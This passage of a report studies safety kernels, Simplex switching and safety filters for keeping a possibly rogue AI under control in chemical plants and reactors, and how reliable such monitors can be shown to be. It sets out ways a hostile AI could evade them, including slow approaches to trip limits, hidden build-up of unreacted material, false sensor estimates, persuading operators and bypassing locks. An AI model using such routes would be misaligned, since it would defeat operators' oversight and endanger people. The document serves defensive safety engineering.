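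Schneider's result also means that several monitors can run together and enforce all their rules at once. Making a monitor stricter never breaks a safety property, and a monitor that forbids everything would satisfy every safety property that can be satisfied at all. This is less reassuring for a plant, because the theory assumes that nothing more happens once a program halts, but the reaction in a reactor vessel continues after its controller has halted.

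#### Events that nobody can prevent

*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) addresses the problem of the clock by dividing events into those a monitor can prevent and those it can only observe. In a plant, a monitor can prevent a command to a valve, but it can only observe a clock tick, a falling water level or a failed pump.

They illustrate the difference with a rule that a delivery must follow every request within three time units. Suppose a request arrives and the clock then ticks three times without a delivery. The rule is not yet broken, because the delivery could still come before the next tick, so the monitor has to let the system continue. The fourth tick breaks the rule, and no monitor can prevent a tick. But a monitor can enforce a rule that nobody may log in for three time units after a failure, since it only has to block logins. A comparable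 rule in a plant would forbid a restart within an hour of a trip.

Engineers can test a proposed rule by asking which event would break it. If a command would break it, the kernel may only need to veto that command. If the passage of time or a change in the plant would break it, the kernel needs some power to act beforehand, or the engineers need a weaker rule.

#### Monitors that can do more than halt

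The other way around Schneider's limit is to give the monitor more powers. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker studied monitors that can also suppress a program's actions and insert actions of their own. They proved that such monitors can enforce every reasonable safety property and some rules that are not safety properties. One such rule is that a program which does anything must eventually carry out an audit.

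When the program orders an action, these monitors hold the action back but let the program continue as if it had happened. If the whole sequence of actions is acceptable, the monitor releases it. A chemical plant could use this method for a recipe, with the kernel holding all the instructions until it has checked the complete set.

Ligatti and colleagues point out that the method fails when a program needs a real response from outside. If a monitor only simulates sending an email, no reply will come. Most control of a running plant depends on real responses. If the kernel holds back an order for more cooling, the vessel does not cool, and the AI's next reading will show it. Actions that depend on timing are also difficult, because a valve movement that is correct now may be wrong a minute later.

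Inserting actions looks more promising for the regulating rod, since the kernel could move the rod whenever the AI failed to. But the kernel would have to determine the correct position, a control engineering problem that the theorem doesn't solve. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) accordingly separates monitors that check every action from systems that also have a trusted controller to fall back on.

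Recent work on AI agents has not removed Schneider's limit. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) studies gates that permit or block an agent's actions. Such a gate can enforce a rule only if the rule is a safety property and the gate can determine from the actions so far whether the agent has followed it. Allowing the gate to make random choices does not extend the range of rules it can enforce. These gates are strictly weaker than the monitors Ligatti and colleagues describe.

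### Cases that test the limits

#### Steps that are harmless alone

A kernel that checked each command separately would miss a slow drift like the half-degree steps described earlier. But Rushby's formula covers whole sequences, so a kernel can catch such a drift if its rules refer to the past and it keeps a record.

The brain surgery device at Virginia took X-ray images to track a small magnet that it moved through the patient's brain. One of its 42 safety rules limited the total dose in an operation to less than 100 millirem. If each image delivers 11 millirem, the patient has received 99 after nine images, and the kernel must block the tenth, even though it is no different from the others. The kernel must therefore add each dose to the total before it allows the exposure, and must keep the total if the computer restarts.

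Schneider describes a monitor with a simpler memory. It enforces a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file, so it needs to record only whether the program has read one. A chemical plant could use the same design to keep bleach and acid apart. Once a vessel has held bleach, the kernel would block any command to add acid until staff had cleaned the vessel.

A safety kernel can therefore rule out dangerous combinations in principle, but somebody has to recognise each one beforehand. A site with 200 valves has 19,900 possible pairs and more than 1.3 million groups of three, which is too many for engineers to consider individually. They need rules about physical quantities, such as temperature or total dose, that cover many combinations.

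#### Hazards that nobody listed

A kernel enforces the rules that people give it. Ammann calls the choice of those rules crucial but leaves it outside the scope of the traffic light paper. The mathematical work on monitors also takes the rules as given. More than 43 rules were expected for the Virginia reactor, which suggests that a first list is rarely complete.

Engineers can reduce the problem by listing what is allowed instead of what is forbidden. A kernel might permit only the temperatures, flows and mixtures that the plant has already used safely. It would block many dangerous actions that nobody had thought of, but also new and better ways of running the plant, which are one of the main reasons for installing an AI. Staff could extend the list after a safety review, though the review would cause some delay.

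A list of permitted conditions still depends on what the kernel can measure. Suppose a supplier delivers a contaminated raw material that makes the reaction run away at 80 °C. Every setting is on the list, and every reading is normal until the temperature starts to climb. *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (2026) describes a similar gap. Its proof of safety is for a mathematical model and applies to a real system only under stated assumptions, one of which is that relevant incidents are reported to the kernel. If an incident should freeze certain actions but nobody reports it, the kernel keeps permitting them.

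In cases like these, the plant is still in danger even though the kernel works as designed. A guarantee of the form P(α) is only as useful as P, and proving that the kernel enforces P does not show that P is the right rule.

#### Harm through other channels

An AI can also do harm that the kernel cannot block, by giving staff bad advice, cancelling a maintenance visit or ordering the wrong chemical. Alfonseca and colleagues warn that any communication with a superintelligent AI can be risky. They cite an experiment by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky which suggests that even an AI that only answers questions could manipulate people.

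A kernel can still help if staff have to act through the same control system. If the AI persuades an operator to withdraw a control rod too quickly, the operator's command also passes through the kernel, which refuses it just as it would refuse the same command from the AI. This protection disappears if the kernel applies looser rules to people than to software. Ammann mentions that a traffic light controller may accept a command from a person at its front panel that it would reject over the network. There are good reasons for such exceptions in plants, especially in emergencies, but each one gives a persuasive AI a way around the kernel.

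Software can also bypass a safety kernel. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* recommends a shared lock on every route by which people or programs can change an instrument's state. It warns that programs connected directly to the equipment can bypass this lock unless the control layer or the instrument enforces it.

The kernel cannot stop a technician from altering equipment by hand. Knight and Wika also did not plan for their prototype to cover everything that operators see. They sorted the rules into 12 categories, one of which was information for operators, and chose to enforce six that were closely tied to operating devices. Enforcing the others would have brought less benefit and made the kernel slower, more expensive and harder to check. A plant could have the kernel send its own readings to a separate display, so that the AI could not falsify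 them, but someone would still have to look at it.

### The computability objection

The most fundamental objection to safety kernels is that it may be mathematically impossible to decide whether an AI will do harm. Alfonseca and colleagues base this argument on the halting problem, which is the problem of deciding whether a program will stop or run for ever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can answer this correctly for every program.

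Their proof is by contradiction. Suppose a perfect checker could always determine whether a program would harm people. Now take any program T and write a new one that first runs T and then does something harmful. The new program causes harm only if T stops, since otherwise it never reaches the harmful part. The checker's verdict would therefore reveal whether T stops, which would solve the halting problem. That is impossible, so the perfect checker cannot exist.

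Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent AI could run any program, and conclude that nobody can compute a strategy that stops it when it would do harm and lets it act when it would not. They accept that approximate methods may be possible, but expect some errors to remain.

The University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk replied in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that the theorem applies to arbitrary programs, whereas engineers work with particular ones. For example, a program that prints one harmless sentence and stops is perfectly predictable. Developers could also design an AI so that it does not run arbitrary programs. This answers the claim that safe AI is mathematically impossible, but it is of limited help with today's learned systems, because nobody yet understands their workings well enough to make such predictions.

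In a plant, a safety kernel checks each action the AI proposes and blocks any it cannot confirm is safe, so it does not have to predict the AI. If the AI commands a control rod to withdraw at 2 mm per second and the limit is 1.5, the kernel only has to compare the two numbers. The comparison takes the same time however capable the AI is.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, works out how much this reply can achieve. A gatekeeper that reads programs in advance and relies on evidence a machine can check can never approve every safe program while refusing every unsafe one. But it does not need to. It needs a list that it can check, which includes everything it is obliged to approve and nothing forbidden. If O is the set of programs that it must approve, A the set that it does approve and P the set that is safe, the requirement is

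O ⊆ A ⊆ P

The gatekeeper may refuse programs that are in P but not in A, even though they are safe. Some operating systems already work this way. They accept small add-on programs into their innermost part only if an automatic checker can prove them safe, so they reject some harmless ones.

This caution can rule out many safe systems. Pérez-Acle examined every possible miniature system with three, four or five states and approved only those that contained no forbidden action anywhere. No unsafe system passed this crude test, but the share of safe systems that passed fell from 71.9% to 47.3% as the systems grew. A very simple rule may therefore become more restrictive as a system becomes more complicated. Better tests would reject fewer safe systems, so these figures cannot be used to predict how much production a plant would lose.

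Replacing the fixed rules with a second AI that estimates whether an action is safe might reduce these losses, but it would remove the guarantee. Pérez-Acle proves that a fast checker of programs must sometimes make a mistake or give no answer. In a simulation with 2.2 million random programs, mistakes were rare, and a test that ran each program for 128 steps caught every unsafe one. But programs written to deceive a particular checker fooled every checker that did not run them for the full time allowed. A rogue AI would resemble these deceptive programs much more than the random ones.

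The original problem can return if the AI submits a whole program for the plant's controllers to run. Pérez-Acle shows that an advance check that is always right can take about as long as running the program. The kernel can instead check each command when the program issues it, as it would a command from the AI.

A command can be harmless now and dangerous later, depending on what the AI does next. The kernel can account for this without predicting the AI, by checking whether it could still bring the plant to a safe state after this command even if every later command from the AI were hostile. For a chemical reactor, that depends on the heat of the reaction, the available cooling and the time the valves take to move. Engineers can misjudge these quantities, but Turing's theorem does not make them impossible to determine.

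## How an override takes control of a running plant

When a safety kernel refuses a command, something still has to run the plant. The computer scientist Lui Sha devised one long-established solution, the Simplex architecture, in which a simple, trusted controller can take over from a complicated, untrusted one.

### The Simplex architecture

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with a program that sorts lists. A programmer has proved a slow sorting program correct but cannot prove a fast one correct. The computer runs the fast program anyway, prevents it from adding, deleting or altering items, and checks that the result is in order, which takes much less work than sorting. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the output is correct whatever the fast program does.

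Valve commands are harder to check, because there is often no way to tell whether a command is the right one. Sha's solution is to check where the command would leave the plant. A poor command is acceptable if the backup controller could still recover afterwards. In a reactor, each cycle of control would go as follows:

1. The sensors send temperatures, flows and valve positions to the AI and to a monitor.
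2. The AI proposes a command.
3. The monitor predicts the state the reactor would reach by the next check if it obeyed.
4. If the backup controller could still bring the reactor to a safe state from there, the monitor passes the command on.
5. If not, the monitor discards the command and the backup controller takes over.

The monitor and the switch do the work of a safety kernel, and the backup controller can act when the AI does nothing.

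The switching rule depends on the recoverable region, the set of states from which the backup controller can always regain control without the plant leaving its safe operating envelope. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021), a paper on self-driving cars, points out that this region is smaller than the set of safe states. A car travelling at 100 km/h ten metres from a wall has not hit anything, but it needs about 50 metres to stop. A monitor that waited for an unsafe state before switching to the backup controller would always act too late.

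If the plant starts inside the recoverable region and every permitted command keeps it there, the backup controller can rescue the plant at any time, however clever or hostile the AI is. This holds only if the sensors are right, the prediction is accurate and the backup controller works.

Sha cites the Boeing 777 as an example from practice. Its normal flight controller is new and complex, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. When the normal controller is in use, the aircraft is supposed to stay within the conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

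### When a reactor has to trip

Consider a reactor that runs hotter than the one described earlier. Damage begins at 200°C, and under its usual controls the temperature never rises faster than 0.5°C per second. Sensing the problem and closing the feed valve take 12 seconds. After that, heat stored in the vessel adds another 12°C. The latest temperature at which the trip can act is

T_trip = T_damage − r × t − S = 200 − (0.5 × 12) − 12 = 182°C

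where r is the fastest rise, t the response time and S the rise from stored heat. At 182°C the reactor is undamaged, but it is at the edge of the recoverable region. A real plant would trip a few degrees earlier to allow for measurement errors.

Now suppose an AI can open the feed and cut the cooling at the same time, and so make the temperature rise by 1.5°C per second. With the same trip, the reactor reaches

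182 + (1.5 × 12) + 12 = 212°C

The trip works as designed, but the reactor is still damaged because the engineers chose its limit for a plant that could not heat up that fast.

The engineers could lower the trip to 170°C, but it would then fire more often in normal operation. They could also keep it at 182°C and install equipment that responds in 4 seconds instead of 12. The cheapest remedy is probably to have the kernel limit the rate of heating by capping the feed and requiring a minimum flow of cooling water whenever the feed is open. The engineers would then have to show that no sequence of permitted commands heats the vessel faster than 0.5°C per second.

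The trip calculation has to use the fastest rise the AI could cause during the response time, whatever the rate is now. If it used the measured rate, the formula would let the reactor run up to 186.8°C at a slow rise of 0.1°C per second. An AI could approach slowly to 186°C and then heat the vessel as fast as possible, and the reactor would peak at 216°C.

An AI could also make the assumed figure for stored heat wrong. If it keeps the vessel cool while adding feed, the chemicals react slowly and build up, and they can release their heat later, even with the feed valve shut. If this adds 20°C instead of 12°C, the reactor reaches 208°C without exceeding the rate limit. The kernel also needs a limit on unreacted material. A thermometer cannot measure this, but the kernel can estimate it by comparing the amount of feed with the heat released so far.

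### Correcting a command instead of replacing the controller

Switching is a drastic response to a small excess. If the AI commands slightly too much feed, a Simplex monitor gives the backup controller control of the whole reactor, which may stop production. A safety filter instead changes the command as little as possible. If the AI commands the feed valve to be 80% open, and the reactor could recover from at most 65%, the filter sends 65%.

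Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a filter for aircraft called Guardrails. It repeatedly simulates a backup manoeuvre, such as a return to level flight, from the aircraft's present state x, and calculates

h_I(x) = min { h_b(φ(T, x)), min h(φ(θ, x)) for 0 ≤ θ ≤ T }

Here φ(θ, x) is the state after θ seconds of the manoeuvre, and h is the margin to the nearest limit, such as a minimum altitude. The term h_b measures how far inside a small, known safe set the aircraft is when the manoeuvre ends after T seconds. If h_I is zero or more, the aircraft can complete the manoeuvre without breaking a limit and can stay safe afterwards, so x is recoverable. As the margin shrinks, the filter blends the two commands:

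command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

with λ rising from 0 to 1. Far from any limit, λ is 0 and the pilot notices nothing.

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, prefer switching. They object that filters can turn on and off rapidly near a limit, which wears out valves and motors, and that two blended commands may cancel each other out. For example, a car heading for a tree can avoid it by steering left or right, but averaging the two commands would send the car straight into the tree.

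A filter also leaves a rogue AI in charge, so the AI can spend months holding the plant at the edge of the recoverable region, where errors in the model matter most. A switch can instead remove the AI until staff have investigated. A plant could use both, with a filter for occasional small corrections and a switch that acts when the corrections become frequent.

### Plants that cannot simply stop

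The backup controller's task is easy for the reactor above because the reaction dies out once the feed stops. A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after shutdown because the radioactive products of fission continue to decay. This decay heat is about 6–7% of full power at first and still about 0.5% a day later. In a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, 0.5% is 15 megawatts, enough to boil away about 500 tonnes of water a day. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, the three operating reactors shut down automatically after the earthquake. The tsunami then disabled the power supply for their cooling, and all three cores melted.

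After a trip in such a plant, the backup controller may have to run pumps and valves for days. This takes electricity and water, so the recoverable region depends on those supplies as well as on the state of the reactor. If the AI half emptied the emergency water tank last week, the region is now smaller, even if every temperature is normal. The kernel must therefore reject commands that would draw the reserves down too far and, if they fall for some other reason, shut the reactor down while enough remains for the backup controller.

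Some chemical batches also need stirring and cooling until the reaction has finished. Engineers have to work out a separate recovery for each stage, because an action that is safe at the start, such as stopping the stirrer, may be dangerous halfway through.

### The cost of needless trips

A kernel that checks a reactor once a second makes about 31.5 million checks a year. If it wrongly detected danger in one check per million, it would stop the plant more than 30 times a year. Each stop interrupts production, and during the shutdown and restart, conditions are unusual and staff have more to do by hand. After enough false alarms, managers would be tempted to loosen the limits or bypass the kernel.

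Jackson and colleagues argue that it is hard to build a monitor for a self-driving car that is simple enough to verify, sensitive enough to catch real danger and tolerant enough to avoid intervening when there is none. Falling snow, for example, reflects the laser beams that a lidar sensor uses to measure distance. A simple monitor might brake for snowflakes, or it might ignore so many reflections that it missed a motorcycle. Software that could distinguish snow from a motorcycle would be hard to verify.

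Their solution requires the main controller to supply evidence that its command is safe. The controller selects lidar readings that show a clear path and submits them with the command. The monitor only has to check the readings, which is easier than finding them, just as checking that Sha's list is sorted is easier than sorting it. The sensor signs each reading cryptographically so that the controller cannot invent any.

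Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, used a driving simulator to measure how much a cautious safety monitor interferes with driving. They made a learned driving system overlook a stationary obstacle and ran each test ten times. With the obstacle in the car's own lane, the car crashed every time without a monitor. A monitor that could only order a full stop prevented every crash, but the car never finished the route. When the obstacle was in the next lane and posed no danger, the car always finished without the monitor, but the monitor stopped it in nine runs out of ten.

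Bansal and colleagues then let the monitor use the learned system's own estimate of where the lanes were. The car finished seven runs out of ten, still without a crash. For these tests, they assumed that the estimate was correct and that no sensor failed. The first assumption would be unsafe with a rogue AI, which could report that a real obstacle was in another lane.

Part of the problem is that the exact recoverable region is usually too hard to calculate, so engineers use a simpler shape that fits inside it. *Safe-visor Architecture for Sandboxing (AI-based) Unverified Controllers in Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhong, Lavaei and colleagues, 2021) says that the ellipses in traditional Simplex designs are usually very conservative and restrict the main controller unnecessarily. More detailed calculations give the controller more room, but they take longer, and the kernel has to finish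 them in time to intervene.

### Tests on robots

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, tested learned controllers on two machines. One was a pendulum that a motor balances upright. They described its state by a list x of two angles and two speeds, and approximated the recoverable region as all states with

xᵀPx < 1

where P is a table of constants that sets the region's shape. The expression is 0 when the pendulum is perfectly balanced. A conventional controller took over when it reached 1 and gave control back only below 0.1, which stopped the two from alternating rapidly. When somebody pushed the pendulum hard, the neural network began to lose it and the conventional controller recovered it.

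Strictly, the monitor should have predicted the next state, since one bad command could carry the pendulum out of the region before the next check. Nesti and colleagues left out this prediction because computing time was limited and the problem never arose in their experiments. It might well arise with a hostile controller, which could choose the most harmful command and when to send it.

The other machine was a small rover in a corridor. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of it, the monitor triggered a stop within a tenth of a second. They also imitated an attack by doubling the network's speed commands. The monitor slowed the rover near the walls, and the rover reached the end of the corridor without an emergency stop.

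Jäger and colleagues measured how early a monitor has to act. Their wheeled robot had to stay within 1 metre of a path while they sabotaged its main controller by reversing its steering. The monitor predicted the robot's movement a short time ahead and switched if the backup controller could no longer recover from the predicted state. In 4,000 idealised simulations, looking ahead by a single control step of 0.05 seconds was always enough. On the real robot it was not. These are the totals for three backup arrangements on circles of three sizes:

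| Look-ahead | Times the backup took over | Breaches of the 1-metre limit | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 48 | 27 | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.31 m |
| 0.50 s | 129 | 3 | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.68 m |

The mathematics was sound, but the model of the robot left out effects such as wheel slip and motor delays, so the real robot needed up to fifteen times as much warning. It would be easy to make a similar error in the reactor calculation. If an ageing feed valve lengthened the response from 12 seconds to 20, a trip at 182°C would let the reactor reach 204°C even at the normal rate of heating.

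Jäger and colleagues then replaced the sabotaged controller with a neural network that had learned from a human driver, and set the look-ahead to 0.6 seconds. In three runs on an outdoor track, the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of the path. The backup controller took over about once per run, for at most about a second. Three runs are too few to establish a failure rate, and this network was not designed to leave the path.

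#### A robot for nuclear inspection

*Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) applies the idea to a robot that inspects nuclear waste stores. Ordinary navigation software drives the robot between inspection points, and a separate safety program stops it if an obstacle comes within 5 cm. In simulation, the navigation software drove the robot too close to obstacles so often that the researchers had to adjust it, and the safety program still had to stop the robot several times afterwards. In a laboratory, they moved obstacles into the robot's path, and it stopped each time it detected one within 5 cm.

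They also proved two properties mathematically. Whenever the safety program registers that the robot is too close, it eventually registers that the robot has stopped. And once it requests a stop, the software that relays commands to the wheels sends only zero speed. These proofs don't show that the robot stops immediately, as the requirement demanded, because the checking tool could not express a deadline and the robot may still be moving when the program registers a stop. At 1 metre per second, a robot covers 5 cm in a twentieth of a second, so the rule prevents collisions only if something else keeps the robot slow near obstacles.

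In this prototype, the navigation and safety programs shared a lidar and a computer, so one fault could have disabled both. Benjumea and colleagues plan to separate them in a final version. They also warn that stopping does not guarantee a safe state, since the robot might stop beside a hazard.

### Evidence from aircraft

The most realistic tests of AI control under supervision come from the X-62A, a US Air Force F-16 fighter that engineers modified so that software can fly it. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) reports that developers in a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, loaded an AI pilot that flew the aircraft against simulated opponents on several flights. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that the team trained a new type of neural network to fly the aircraft within six months.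 In April 2024, DARPA announced that the programme had made 21 test flights, including mock dogfights with a crewed F-16. Safety pilots on board could switch the AI off, but never needed to during the dogfights.

Nobody had to take over in the dogfights, so they are better evidence about the AI's flying than about the override. The backup controller was also a trained human with no other duties, which few plants could afford. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a hazard analysis for a similar flight test, lists other conditions that make recovery easier, including clear weather, planned scenarios and a minimum altitude high enough to rule out hitting the ground.

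Singletary and colleagues tested the Guardrails filter on the X-62A in fourteen test scenarios over five flights. It kept the aircraft within its altitude, g-force and position limits every time, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. A pilot trying to defeat the filter is a better stand-in for a rogue AI than a neural network that only makes mistakes. But fourteen successes out of fourteen are statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to about 19%, and an AI could practise against a copy of the filter thousands of times. All these flights also had a human pilot. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) applied a related filter to a neural network pilot, but only in a simulation of the X-62A.

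#### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

Auto GCAS has a much longer record in everyday use. When this software predicts that a US fighter jet is about to hit the ground, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The manufacturer's page, Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, counts 12 F-16s and 13 pilots, and The EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* adds three F-22s. The totals probably differ because the pages date from different times and cover different aircraft.

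Popular Science reports on two pilots who lost consciousness during hard manoeuvres over Nevada. The system took over at about 2,600 feet above the ground in one case and 4,000 feet in the other, and both pilots woke during the pull-up and helped to complete it. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes an earlier case in which the system rescued a pilot from a steep strafing dive at the "very last possible second". Because the system acts so late, pilots can fly low on purpose without constant interruptions.

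The laboratory also says that the system can prevent 98% of crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, but this figure describes its capability, not its record in service. The number of rescues doesn't give a success rate either, because it leaves out the times the system failed to act or pulled up needlessly. Still, the rescues are strong evidence that a simple override can work in ordinary service. The task suits such an override unusually well because the ground does not move, the same short manoeuvre works almost everywhere, and an unnecessary pull-up seldom does harm.

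#### The Boeing 737 MAX

On the Boeing 737 MAX, an automatic intervention made a safe situation deadly. A function called MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, that sensor gave false readings. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, the pilots lost control, and 346 people died in the two crashes. Poor maintenance and a lack of information for pilots also contributed to the Lion Air crash.

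MCAS was not an AI and did not supervise one, but it had the same kind of power as a kernel with a backup controller. The human pilots were right about the state of the aircraft, and the automatic function overruled them on the basis of a broken instrument. Adding an override therefore removes some accidents and makes others possible. (Sensor readings that somebody has falsified on purpose are a separate problem.)

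Boeing's redesign compares both sensors and keeps MCAS off if they disagree. It also lets MCAS act only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and never with more force than the pilots can counter. Auto GCAS and the original MCAS both took control from a pilot, but a needless pull-up by Auto GCAS usually leaves the aircraft higher and safe, while a needless push towards the ground by MCAS could destroy it.

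### From robots and aircraft to plants

The same distinction applies to a chemical plant. Closing the feed to a reactor by mistake usually wastes only a batch, so a kernel can do it on weak evidence. Venting a tank or flooding a vessel by mistake could cause the accident the kernel is meant to prevent, so those actions need agreement between independent sensors. When sensors disagree, many plants have the advantage over aircraft that they can shut down, whereas the redesigned MCAS does nothing.

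It is harder to decide whether operators should be able to overrule the kernel. The 737 MAX pilots needed a quick and obvious way to overrule the plane's automation. But an AI could persuade operators to misuse an override, as it could with any exception for staff. One compromise would let operators stop a harmful intervention by the kernel and put the plant in a safe state by hand, but not return control to the AI without a review.

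In some respects a plant is easier to protect than a robot. The reactor's kernel has seconds to act instead of the robot's fraction of a second, and it reads thermometers and flow meters instead of interpreting a street. The backup controller also does not have to run the plant as well as the AI does. At Yokkaichi, for example, a backup would only need to bring the distillation column to a safe state.

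Other features of plants make the problem harder. Sensors don't directly measure much of what matters inside a vessel, such as unreacted material or dirt on a cooling surface. Many plants are one of a kind and need their own backup controller, whereas robots or fighter jets of the same model can share one. Jäger and colleagues could drive their robot off its path to test an override, but engineers cannot drive a full reactor to the edge of a runaway. They can time the valves and sensors on the real equipment, but for the chemistry they have to rely on small-scale experiments and calculation.

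None of these experiments used a general-purpose AI with broad authority over a plant. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) recommend Simplex as the last layer of protection for machines that use foundation models, but would not let the models control the machines directly. A company that does give an AI direct control should redo the trip calculation each time it extends the AI's authority, because each new valve the AI can move may change how fast the reactor can heat up.

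## How reliable a safety kernel can be shown to be

The trip calculation for a reactor assumes that the kernel acts when the temperature reaches the limit. No equipment works every time, so engineers also have to ask how often the kernel would fail. A demand is an occasion on which a protective function has to act, and the function's probability of failure on demand is the chance that it fails to do its job then.

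For one plant with a well-behaved controller, a modestly reliable safety kernel may be enough. If a reactor needs its trip once every ten years and the trip fails one time in 10,000, it will fail when needed about once every 100,000 years on average. When thousands of plants depend on such kernels, each kernel needs a failure probability too small to check by ordinary testing.

### Integrity levels and the number of sites

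IEC 61508, an international standard for protective systems that use electronics or software, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). For functions that act only occasionally, each level covers a tenfold range of failure probabilities. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2008), a guide for Britain's nuclear inspectors, lists the ranges in the table below.

The other columns apply them to 10,000 sites with one demand each every ten years, or 1,000 demands a year in total, using the least reliable function that each level allows. The last column gives the number of tests without a failure that would justify 99% confidence that a function is at least that reliable.

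| Level | Chance of failure per demand | Failures across 10,000 sites | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 100 a year | 44 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 10 a year | 460 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 a year | 4,600 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 every ten years | 46,000 |
| Beyond the standard's levels | 1 in 1 billion | 1 every million years | 4.6 billion |

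At the bottom of SIL 4, where the kernel has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on each demand, the 10,000 sites would have one failure every ten years between them. That might be tolerable if each failure could cause a major accident, but people would want failures to be far rarer if one could cause a global catastrophe. If they accepted one failure in a million years, during which there would be a billion demands, the kernel could fail on only one demand in a billion.

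An independent relief valve that works 99 times out of 100 would ease the kernel's target to 1 in 10 million, but some hazards have no equivalent safeguard.

A SIL rating is also weaker evidence than it appears. The standard recommends stricter design practices for each higher level, but a company can follow all of them without measuring how often its product fails. In their short retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) called it astonishing that engineers still did not agree on what those practices prove about a system's reliability.

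Littlewood and Strigini's original paper, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), calculated how much confidence a record of past success justifies. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 20 successes that is about 95%. This leaves a 5% doubt, which is enormous when the target is one in a billion.

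### What testing can establish

Suppose testers draw n demands at random from those the kernel will meet in service, and it handles all of them correctly. If its true failure probability is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 99% confidence, the testers need enough tests that a kernel this unreliable would pass them all only 1% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.01, which gives n ≈ 4.6/p

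For a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, this comes to about 46,000 tests, which ONR rounds up to 50,000. For 1 in a billion, it comes to 4.6 billion. If each test replays one minute of plant behaviour in real time, a single machine needs about a month to run the 46,000 tests and almost 9,000 years to run the 4.6 billion. If the kernel fails a single test, the testers have to start again, because the repaired kernel is a different program.

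In 1993, Butler and Finelli of NASA worked through the same problem for flight software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their target was one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. They would expect to wait more than a million years for the first failure if they tested one copy of the software, and 114 years if they tested 10,000 copies.

They also asked whether testers could fix bugs as they found them and extrapolate from the trend. For one experimental program, the trend implied that testers would have to remove 23 bugs before the software met the target. Finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. The common bugs appear early, and the remaining ones are rare and slow to find. Littlewood and Strigini found the same pattern in a military command system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time grew almost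 twelvefold, but the average time between failures grew less than fourfold.

#### Faster computers

Faster computers and simulators might make this much testing feasible. Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can process them quickly. A system that receives one input a day and takes a tenth of a second per test would need 1.3 years of testing to reach their target. A kernel's trip function seems to fit this exception, since the demands on it are years apart. If a simulator could run one demand per second, 10,000 simulators would finish 4.6 billion tests in less than a week.

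Littlewood and Strigini accepted in 2011 that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, but pointed out that the doubt then shifts to the test equipment, including the program that decides whether each response was correct. Suppose one real demand in a million involves something the simulator leaves out, such as a corroded cable that makes a reading flicker. The kernel could fail on every such demand and still pass all 4.6 billion tests. Its real failure probability would then be 1 in a million, a thousand times the target.

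Safety kernels are harder to test in simulation when their rules depend on the past. For a kernel that tracks unreacted material, for example, the simulator has to produce realistic histories as well as realistic temperatures, and an error in the kernel's running total might appear only after weeks of operation.

Running the kernel in real plants avoids the simulator but brings back the waiting. By Littlewood and Strigini's calculation, someone who starts with no opinion about a system and watches it run for a time t₀ without a failure should put the chance that it lasts a further time t at

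t₀/(t₀ + t)

After ten years without a failure, the chance of another ten without one is 50%, and the chance of another 990 is 1%. Anyone who claims better odds has to start with a strong belief in the system and justify that belief with something other than its record.

#### What is still measurable

These limits apply to extreme reliability targets, and testing is still valuable for lower ones. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4, while recognising that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Where they can, a company that only follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

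Littlewood and Strigini also complained that people cited them for a universal limit of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000, which they had never proposed. The reliability that engineers can demonstrate depends on the system. A nuclear protection system might in principle be a few lines of code with no operating system, whereas air traffic control involves vast networks of interacting software. A safety kernel is closer to the nuclear protection system, if its designers manage to keep it small.

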